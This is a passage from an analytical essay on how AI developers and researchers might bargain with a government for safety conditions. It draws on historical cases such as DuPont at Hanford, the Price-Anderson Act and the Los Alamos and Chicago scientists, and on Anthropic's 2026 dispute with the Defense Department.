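Ostrowski (2023), in *The Twilight of Resource Nationalism*, objects that people use "resource nationalism" as shorthand for all sorts of disputes between states and companies, and assume that high prices and the obsolescing bargain cause most of them. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that international investment agreements now protect investors from renegotiation, so governments must get the first contract right. If so, the premise that nobody can enforce the government's promise is false for many mining companies. But these agreements generally protect only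 foreign investors, so an American developer in a dispute with the US government would normally have to rely on American courts.

For AI, Kobrin's finding matters most while a developer keeps producing better models than the project can. In the numerical example, the project's value without the developer reached 95 in month 14, so the developer could obtain a concession of only 2.5. If the developer has by then built a new model that raises the project's value with the developer's cooperation from 100 to 130, it can obtain 17.5, almost as much as at the start.

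This protection disappears if the government takes over whatever produces the improvements. A project that has only last year's weights will soon want this year's, but one that also has the researchers and data centres can make its own. A project whose existing models could do much of the research might also be able to. The premise therefore holds well for weights but is much less secure for a developer's continuing ability to improve them.

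### When the government comes to depend on a supplier

Leverage can also rise after the handover. Klein and colleagues reverse their printing example so that the owner of the press puts pressure on the publisher, and suggest that this version may be more realistic. A newspaper has to come out every day, so if the owner threatens to pull the press out, the publisher faces large losses at once, even though the threat breaks the contract and a court might forbid it. The owner can therefore push the rent above $5,500, for instance by claiming that the press has broken down or costs more to maintain, which is hard to disprove. Book publishers run less risk, because a book can wait and printers anywhere in the country can do the job.

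An AI developer would be in the press owner's position if government agencies built their daily work around its models and only the developer could run, update and repair them. As agencies scrapped their older systems, the project's value without the developer would fall. If it fell from 60 to 40, the concession the developer could obtain would rise from 20 to 30. The developer would then have less need to settle everything at the start, and could ask for further conditions whenever its contract came up for renewal.

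But the developer has leverage only while the government depends on it and not just on its model. A department that has the weights and staff who can run them may use the model for everything and still ignore the company that made it.

Officials can also foresee becoming dependent on a supplier and respond by turning to others, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic, or by taking over the supplier. Klein and colleagues expect that when the value of one asset depends heavily on another, the same party will tend to own both. They use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. By the same reasoning, if the government's dependence on a developer gives the developer more leverage, it also gives the government more reason to take control of it.

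### Asking for institutions

A party whose power will soon fade has to decide what kind of concession to ask for. Acemoglu and Robinson studied a starker form of this problem in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) to explain why ruling elites have sometimes given the poor the vote.

In their model, a rich elite sets the taxes, and the poor majority can threaten a revolution. A revolution destroys part of that year's output, so the poor lose less by revolting in a recession, when there is less to destroy. The threat therefore lasts only as long as the recession, and recessions are occasional. During a recession, the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor. But the poor know that the elite will stop paying once the recession ends and the threat disappears.

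Let T be the most the poor can get this year if the elite buys them off, and R the total value to them of revolting. W_E is what they can expect from next year onwards if the elite stays in power, and β, a number below 1, is the weight they give to the future. Payments prevent a revolution only if

T + βW_E ≥ R.

If the left side falls short, the elite can't fix it by paying more, since T is already the maximum, but it can extend the vote. That replaces W_E with W_D, the value of living in a democracy from next year on, which is higher because the poor now set the taxes in good years as well. This year's payment is T in both cases, so the poor's gain comes from the change in who makes later decisions.

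A developer, legislator or ally with temporary leverage has a similar choice, though none of them can threaten anything like a revolution. Suppose one of them values outside inspection at 4 units a year and has leverage for one year. Without discounting the future, a ten-year promise of inspections is worth 40 if the government keeps it, but only 4 if inspections stop when the leverage does. An inspectorate that is half as thorough but lasts all ten years is worth 20. So whoever has the leverage should give up a good deal of strictness for durability, and ask for a change in who makes later decisions, such as a vote for outsiders on the body that approves new models.

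The case for institutions is weaker when the threat returns often. In the model, more frequent recessions make it easier for the elite to avoid extending the vote, because the poor can expect the elite to pay them again soon. Similarly, a legislator whose vote the government needs every year can accept a promise that lasts a year. Congress has lately renewed the Defense Production Act for months at a time, which gives legislators repeated chances to bargain, but a developer that can hand over its weights only once lacks those chances.

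The people an institution restrains may also be able to abolish it. In the model, the elite can mount a coup but loses some output by doing so. If that loss is small enough, the elite gives the poor the vote in one recession and takes it away in another. Argentina, one of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples, introduced universal male suffrage in 1912 and then had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with returns to democracy in between. If the loss is somewhat larger, the poor can prevent coups by keeping taxes low during recessions. But a democracy that redistributes too little doesn't satisfy the poor in the first place. Likewise, officials might abolish a right to halt training and leave a right of inspection alone, but inspection that never changes a decision isn't worth much in exchange for the weights.

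Delay is also dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that when a land reform takes effect some time after it becomes law, the elite can use the interval to mount a coup, even in a democracy that would otherwise have been safe. They cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. In Chile, 43 per cent of the land that Allende's government had expropriated went back to its former owners or left the reform in other ways. An inspectorate that needs a year to hire its staff would similarly give officials time to undo the safety conditions, so it should be working before the developer hands anything over.

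Constitutional limits help only while people expect them to last, and Acemoglu and Robinson leave open how durable they are. Expecting a democracy to survive can itself make it more likely to survive, because people then make investments that pay off only under democracy. A coup would destroy more value as a result, which makes it less attractive.

In an extension of the model, the elite can also avoid reform by paying for an army that removes the threat of revolution. It does so if the army costs less than the taxes it would pay under democracy. In bargaining over AI, penalties for refusal correspond to the army. The more the government stands to lose from a proposed institution, the further it will be willing to go to coerce the holder instead.

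Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats the poor as one player, which may be the assumption that fits AI worst. They justify it by supposing that those who join a revolution share in the spoils, so each person has a private reason to take part. But researchers and companies would benefit from a safer project whether or not they had joined others in refusing to sign, so each is tempted to sign early. As a result, they may never ask for a lasting institution that they could have obtained by acting together.

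## What AI companies can withhold

Before an AI developer bargains for safety conditions, it needs to know which of its assets the government could soon get without its help. It can withhold its model weights, its engineering knowledge, its help in running and renewing its models, and its agreement not to fight a takeover in court.

Model weights are the easiest asset for a company to lose control of, and the government may already have a working copy. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models that Anthropic offers to national-security customers. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it. Anthropic can still refuse to supply the next model. Officials would find it harder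 to obtain undelivered weights lawfully, since the Defense Production Act is poorly suited to obtaining them. But those weights are often stored in another company's data centres, and officials could approach that company instead.

Some engineering knowledge is written down, in training code and records of past experiments, and officials with access could copy it within days. The rest is in the heads of the staff, and the company controls it only while they stay. Rival developers also know much of it, so a government refused by one developer can often turn to another.

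Help with running a model is harder to replace. A delivered model doesn't wear out, but a customer that stops receiving new ones falls behind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote that the Defense Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems. That deadline is a rough guide to how long a switch takes, because officials set it during a dispute.

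A developer that consents also spares the government a lawsuit. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, so a court can stop officials within three weeks. But the injunction left the department free to change suppliers. Refusing consent therefore hurts a government most when it wants to seize something without clear legal authority, and much less when it only wants to buy elsewhere.

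| What the developer withholds | Could officials compel it? | How soon could they copy or replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights it has already delivered | They don't need to | At once |
| Weights it still holds | Doubtful without a new statute | Hours, once they have access |
| Written engineering knowledge | Doubtful without a new statute | Days to copy, probably months to use without the staff |
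| Help with running and renewing models | They could order service, but hardly good work | About six months, going by the deadline for removing Claude |
| Consent without litigation | No | No substitute, though a statute would weaken the developer's case |

Apart from the six months, these times are estimates. They also assume that another developer has a model nearly as good.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

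American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. Officials did not treat those limits as a security problem at the time, and they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

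In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department platform. The department now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

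Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

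These threats are hard to reconcile, as Judge Lin pointed out in the order, because one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other that it is a danger to it. They also suggest different estimates of Anthropic's leverage. A government has reason to compel work from a supplier it can't manage without, but it can bear the consequences of punishing one it doesn't need. After Anthropic refused on 26 February, the administration chose to punish the company.

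On 27 February Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the department. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a determination dated 3 March, which Anthropic received on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here".

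Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the difference between them decided the court cases. Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco and the 2018 Act designation before the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

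Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to stop dealing with it. The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She also said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

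The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to refuse certain tasks. The court also noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem, according to the record before Lin. On free speech, Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company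 advocated regulation.

Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. It appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", which in her view limit it to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach any contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take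 the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, as does Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the defence work they applied to. Its refusal did little to stop the department getting what it wanted, because other developers would sell the department a model for any lawful use. In the terms of the earlier example, the project was already worth almost as much to the government without Anthropic as with it.

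The penalty was also smaller than the threat. Hegseth had announced a ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors, but the Justice Department conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic still expected the full measures, if courts allowed them, to eliminate at least half of its defence-related revenue and to cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the dispute. Yet it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market flotation on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had so many other customers, which a developer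 that depended on government contracts probably could not have done.

Anthropic also chose not to use the department's need for Claude during the phase-out as leverage. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful, but Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Withdrawing support during military operations might have endangered soldiers, and it would have given officials real evidence for their claim that Anthropic was a saboteur. A responsible developer therefore can't credibly threaten to withdraw support when that would hurt the government most.

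A new model strengthened Anthropic's position more than any threat did. On 7 April it announced that it would provide Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos, and senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei. This fits Kobrin's finding that companies keep their bargaining power where technology keeps changing. But Anthropic committed substantial resources to the work at no cost to national-security customers, and the department did not restore Anthropic's two prohibitions in return. On 20 November Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk on CNBC, and said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms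 excluded weapons development and battlefield management, which would be much broader restrictions than the two prohibitions in the court record.

How long Anthropic's leverage lasted depends on the starting point. The prohibitions survived for about two years after agencies first used Claude, but the department was demanding their removal within months of signing the July 2025 agreement. Hegseth's deadline then gave Anthropic three days. This looks much like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, except that the department acquired rival suppliers and did not have to take over Anthropic's assets.

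The dispute is weaker evidence about safety conditions on a state project, because Anthropic was bargaining over limits on use, not over how the department might train a model. Officials described the limits as a private veto over military operations, which made compromise politically difficult. They might object less to an outside laboratory testing models for dangerous behaviour before deployment, since the laboratory would not be telling a commander what to do. A right to halt a training run would be closer to a veto. The dispute is therefore much better evidence of the government's willingness to punish a supplier it can replace than of whether it would accept controls on development from one it can't.

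The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more directly, because it raises the penalty every developer must expect. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, a developer that keeps the power to shape later models gives officials grounds to exclude it. Katsas also held that the department could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. If the ruling stands, developers may be safer asking for checks by an independent body than for checks they carry out themselves.

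### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI negotiated at a good moment, as the department was about to lose the developer it had relied on most for classified work. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allow the department to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to let them direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. Within days, after public criticism, the two sides added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

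The weapons clause binds the department less than Anthropic's prohibition would have, because it depends partly on the department's own policies. If officials relaxed their policy on human control, the clause would become less restrictive too. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's announced safety arrangements "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the work, so he had an obvious reason to be harsh.

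OpenAI did obtain practical controls, however. By its own account, it runs the models from the cloud with its own safety filters, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, and its restrictions were only contractual. OpenAI may therefore be better able to notice a violation, even though its promise is weaker on paper. This would give OpenAI some continuing leverage, as long as the department needs its service and doesn't ask for a copy of the weights to run on its own.

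Google's agreement for classified work followed in April 2026. According to press accounts, it permits any lawful government purpose. It also states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The statement of intent is a weak limit if the government decides what oversight is appropriate.

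One would expect this sequence when several suppliers can do the same job. OpenAI's leverage probably peaked for a few days around 27 February, when the department wanted to show that it had a replacement. By the time Google negotiated, the department already had OpenAI and xAI. But the companies may also have got different terms because they wanted different things, and there is no sign that Google pushed for a stronger clause and failed to get it.

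### The threat to leave the country

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that threatening to move abroad would give a developer almost no bargaining power, because the president could use his existing powers to stop the move.

To become independent of the US government, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. The president can restrict exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, and shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the company does not sell them. He can also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison. A company also could not move secretly, because it would need to take millions of chips and hundreds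 or thousands of employees, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time.

A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood concludes that it would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and chipmakers elsewhere depend on American equipment and software. Banks that want to do business in the United States would also have to refuse the company as a customer.

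Redwood's case is strong for a company that tries to take its computing power with it, but less certain for one that takes only its model weights. The emergency powers law exempts informational materials, and a company would argue that weights qualify, though this would not help it obtain chips. Redwood is also guessing how much political anger a departure would cause, but the reaction to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term makes its guess plausible.

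Threatening to move could even make a developer's position worse. If it announced that it was considering a move, officials would have a reason to tighten export controls before it had moved anything. Redwood also points out that preventing a departure is much easier than nationalising a company, so leaving may become impossible well before consolidation begins. A developer can still threaten to close down, but its owners would lose nearly everything, and officials could recruit its staff. Individual employees can also leave, but that gives leverage to them rather than to the company.

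### DuPont and the plutonium works

DuPont's bargaining position in 1942 was far better than Anthropic's, because the government had no comparable company to turn to. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, needed a company to design, build and operate factories for plutonium, a metal that chemists had so far made only in tiny amounts. DuPont was a chemical company with its own engineering department and long experience of turning laboratory processes into very large plants. Its managers were reluctant because they doubted that the process would work in time, worried about its dangers, and remembered that critics in the 1930s had called DuPont and other munitions makers "merchants of death".

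In late 1942, DuPont agreed to work on the atomic bomb for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It gave up any patents from the work and said it would leave the atomic business after the war. In return, the government protected the company against losses and liability. DuPont did not want to be accused of profiting from the bomb, so it used its leverage to secure protection from legal claims and a clean exit from the business rather than a higher fee. The low fee therefore does not show that it bargained weakly.

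None of these terms limited what the government did with the plutonium. But DuPont also influenced safety through its control of the engineering. Its engineers' worries about an accident helped persuade Groves to put the plants at Hanford, a remote site in Washington state, rather than near Knoxville, Tennessee. The engineers also gave the first large reactor 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists thought about 1,500 would be enough. In September 1944 the reactor shut down after a few hours because xenon, a by-product, was absorbing neutrons. The spare channels let the operators add enough fuel to overcome the problem.

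The extra channels were more a margin for reliability than a safety measure, and the contract did not require them. DuPont could include them because it made the day-to-day decisions. In Grossman and Hart's theory, whoever controls an asset makes the decisions that the contract leaves open. An AI developer that still runs training inside a state project could similarly delay a run to finish its tests, or add more monitoring than officials had asked for. If officials take over those decisions, the developer would have to negotiate for each precaution.

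DuPont's leverage lasted nearly four years, from the autumn of 1942 until General Electric took over Hanford in September 1946. This was largely because DuPont supplied an organisation that was building and running a plant for the first time. Groves could not copy it, and changing contractors during the war would have delayed the work by months. By 1946 the plant was working, its procedures were written down, and another company could run it. The government kept its promise to let DuPont go, and in 1950 it asked the company back to build another set of reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina. A government has a reason to treat a contractor well if it may want to hire that contractor again.

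The comparison with DuPont has limits. Wartime patriotism made DuPont willing to accept terms it would have refused in peacetime, and Groves told its managers that Germany might be ahead. The government also had no competitor to DuPont that had already built a plutonium plant, while in 2026 it can choose among several AI developers.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Companies with leverage may not use it for safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own nuclear reactors, and the government badly wanted them to build some. Manufacturers and electricity companies replied that an accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

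Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The government promised up to $500 million in compensation on top of the private insurance, and the Act capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at $560 million. The cap equalled 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Victims would have to bear any losses above it unless Congress voted more money.

The companies had used the fact that the government needed them to reduce their own financial risk. This did nothing to make a very large accident less likely, and it slightly weakened their financial reason to prevent one. A reactor's owner would still lose the reactor, however, and the Act at least guaranteed a fund, whereas an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth little.

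Legislators added a safety measure to the same Act. Senator Clinton Anderson was angry that the Atomic Energy Commission had approved a reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its own safety advisers, and had kept their report from the public. The Act gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent basis in law and required it to review power reactors and publish its reports. The companies wanted the liability cap enough to accept these requirements. So even where a company's leverage makes a deal possible, someone else may have to ask for the safety condition.

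The industry's bargaining position was strongest for about three years, between the 1954 law and the 1957 Act. Companies could still walk away before they built reactors, but not easily afterward. The cap has lasted far longer because Congress has repeatedly renewed the original ten-year Act, most recently in 2024 for 40 years. The companies and their suppliers had good reason to lobby for each renewal, but a safety condition may not have such well-funded supporters.

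AI developers would face a similar temptation. A company entering a state project would want protection from lawsuits if a model it helped build caused a disaster, and officials could grant that protection while giving up little in the short term. The more leverage the company used to get it, the less it would have left to bargain for inspections.

### Could developers bargain together?

Developers that can replace one another have much more leverage if they refuse together, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to sell unless the customer accepts common terms.

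The Supreme Court has ruled on such a refusal aimed at a government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city depended on them and gave in within two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court held that the boycott was plainly illegal, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. The case shows that a joint refusal can be effective, but that a good cause may be little help in defending it in court.

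A boycott over inspection rights would not concern price, so a court might examine its effects more carefully before ruling it illegal. But safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price because, they said, cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A developer's lawyers would probably advise against relying on a safety defence, particularly when the government it is bargaining with also enforces competition law.

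Developers may lawfully insist on the same published condition if each decides to do so without an agreement between them. They may also lobby together, even for laws that would restrict competition. The Defense Production Act's procedure for voluntary agreements gives participants a defence against competition claims, but only if the government sponsors the agreement. The procedure could therefore help officials who want common safety standards across the industry, but it is of little use to developers who want to pressure those officials.

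Rivalry may be a bigger obstacle than law. OpenAI's deal came within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and competition law had not forced it to sign. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations, whose members include Google, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. But filing a brief doesn't require a company to give up a contract. Trade associations that supported Anthropic before Lin also stressed their fear that their own members could suffer similar treatment without any hearing. Developers could find it easier to unite around this shared interest in limiting the government's penalties than around any particular safety condition.

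Joint lobbying for a safety condition has an advantage over a joint refusal to work without it, because developers don't have to trust their rivals to keep refusing. If Congress required independent testing in every government contract for frontier models, no developer could win business by offering to skip the testing.

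## What key researchers can withhold

A government that seizes an AI developer gets its computers and model weights, but the researchers still choose whether to come to work. They can refuse to join the project, leave it after joining, or refuse as a group to work until officials meet a demand. These threats give them leverage only if officials believe they'll follow through.

The threat to refuse to join is the easiest to believe, because a researcher who already has a good job can carry it out by staying where she is. She has leverage if the project can't hire anyone equally good and she says what would change her mind.

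A researcher's threat to leave is less convincing, because she would lose her salary, perhaps some unvested shares, and any say in what the project does next. An offer from another employer or a resignation letter signed in advance makes the threat more credible. She can also leave only once, because afterward she has nothing left to withhold.

Organised refusal can do far more damage than one researcher's refusal, but it depends on researchers trusting each other to take part. Suppose the project would lose 40 units of value if its whole research staff walked out and almost nothing if one person did. Each researcher can then reason that leaving would change little and harm her a great deal. For its threat to be credible, the group needs many members, some assurance that they will act together, and preferably somewhere else for them to work.

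The Google and OpenAI employees who opposed the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 worked on the second of these. They wrote that their letter was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They asked their companies' leaders to stand firm but did not commit to resigning.

### Los Alamos in 1943

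In early 1943 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was recruiting staff for a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that would design the atomic bomb. General Groves wanted the scientists to serve in uniform, and Oppenheimer had agreed. But many of the people he needed already had war work elsewhere, often developing radar at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

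On 30 January Oppenheimer met two of the physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, at a New York hotel. Seidel, in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, quotes Bacher's recollection that they were "horrified" to learn that scientists would take army commissions. They argued that a laboratory under military orders would lose its scientific autonomy. Oppenheimer passed the objection to James Conant, a senior government science adviser, and wrote that if the government did not meet the physicists' conditions, the men from MIT would stay away and others who had planned to come would reconsider.

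*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) came in reply less than four weeks later, on 25 February, and divided the work into two periods. In the first, the laboratory would be strictly civilian, under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. In the second, which would start no earlier than 1 January 1944, the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers. Nobody hired in the first period would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer would direct the scientific work and be responsible for secrecy among the civilians, while an army officer would run the site and the guards. Groves kept overall executive responsibility, and Oppenheimer could show the letter to potential recruits.

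These terms exposed the scientists to hold-up. The government would get its staff at once and could put them under military command a year later, when they had moved their families to New Mexico and were well into the work. To guard against this, Bacher submitted his resignation when he accepted the job, effective the day the laboratory became military. He would not have to decide in the middle of a war whether to quit, and Groves knew in advance that militarising the laboratory would mean losing him. Rabi stayed at MIT and became a consultant.

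The army never militarised the laboratory. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview*, recorded in 1983, Bacher said that as far as he knew Groves never mentioned the subject again, because he had come to agree that a military laboratory would not work. If so, the condition lasted mainly because Groves lost interest in breaking it. Bacher's resignation may still have helped by keeping the question from being reopened until the civilian laboratory had proved itself.

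The concession was also narrow. It settled who gave the scientists their orders but did not limit how the government built or used the bomb. It also did not persuade everyone. Seidel counts only 15 who came out of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit, so the project could manage without more than half of the people it had wanted most. It probably could not have managed if nearly all of them had refused, as Oppenheimer's warning implied.

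### The Chicago scientists in 1945

The best-known protests inside the Manhattan Project came two years later from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven Chicago scientists led by James Franck finished a report arguing against this.

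In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, they argued, the United States should still delay revealing the bomb, because revealing it would start an arms race by the next morning. They did not rule out using it on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

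Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising Franck's committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and the Interim Committee's other scientific advisers reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (*Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1945). The Interim Committee sided with them on 21 June (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

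Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. His first petition, which got 59 signatures in Chicago, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. To broaden its support, he wrote a milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he and 69 colleagues signed on 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. They asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. More people signed at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, until the military stopped the petition there as a security risk.

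Szilard's petition went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard probably didn't expect to succeed. Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, writes in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard knew he could not dissuade the government and wanted scientists to put their objections on record.

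### Did timing make the difference?

By July 1945 the government hardly needed the Chicago laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab*, the plutonium reactors at Hanford needed very little help from Chicago once they were running in late 1944. In February 1945 Groves restricted the laboratory to supporting other sites and doing limited research, and by March every division except health had lost at least a fifth of its staff. If all 70 signers had walked out in July, the bombs would almost certainly have been ready on the same day. In early 1943, by contrast, Los Alamos had no other staff to rely on.

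This fits the argument that leverage falls once a project has what it needs. But the two groups also asked for very different things. Civilian status was a small concession for Groves, and probably made the laboratory work better. The Chicago scientists wanted to change how the United States ended a war, and officials thought many American lives depended on it. A government will accept a walkout if it expects the concession to hurt it more, however early the demand comes.

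The scientists also dealt with different people in 1943 and 1945. In 1943 they complained to Oppenheimer, who needed them and had good reason to argue their case to Groves and Conant, who could grant their requests. In 1945 their requests had to pass through Compton, who disagreed with Franck, and Groves, who disliked Szilard. Friendlier intermediaries would have gotten the petition to Truman, but his advisers had already recommended using the bomb.

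Neither Franck nor Szilard threatened to withhold anything. Franck's committee wrote that it did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, and the scientific advisers went further, denying that scientists had any "proprietary rights" in the matter. Their protests were advice in the sense used here. By contrast, in 1943 Rabi had declined to move to Los Alamos, and Bacher had attached a resignation to his acceptance.

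Two other episodes help to separate the effect of timing from that of other factors. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in the spring of 1943 over compartmentalisation, Groves's policy of telling each person only what the job required. He left early enough to hurt the project, but Groves kept the policy because he thought it essential to secrecy. In July 1945, the Los Alamos staff stayed silent, although they were still preparing the bombs and so had far more to withhold than anyone in Chicago. Edward Teller had a copy of Szilard's petition and meant to circulate it, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts.

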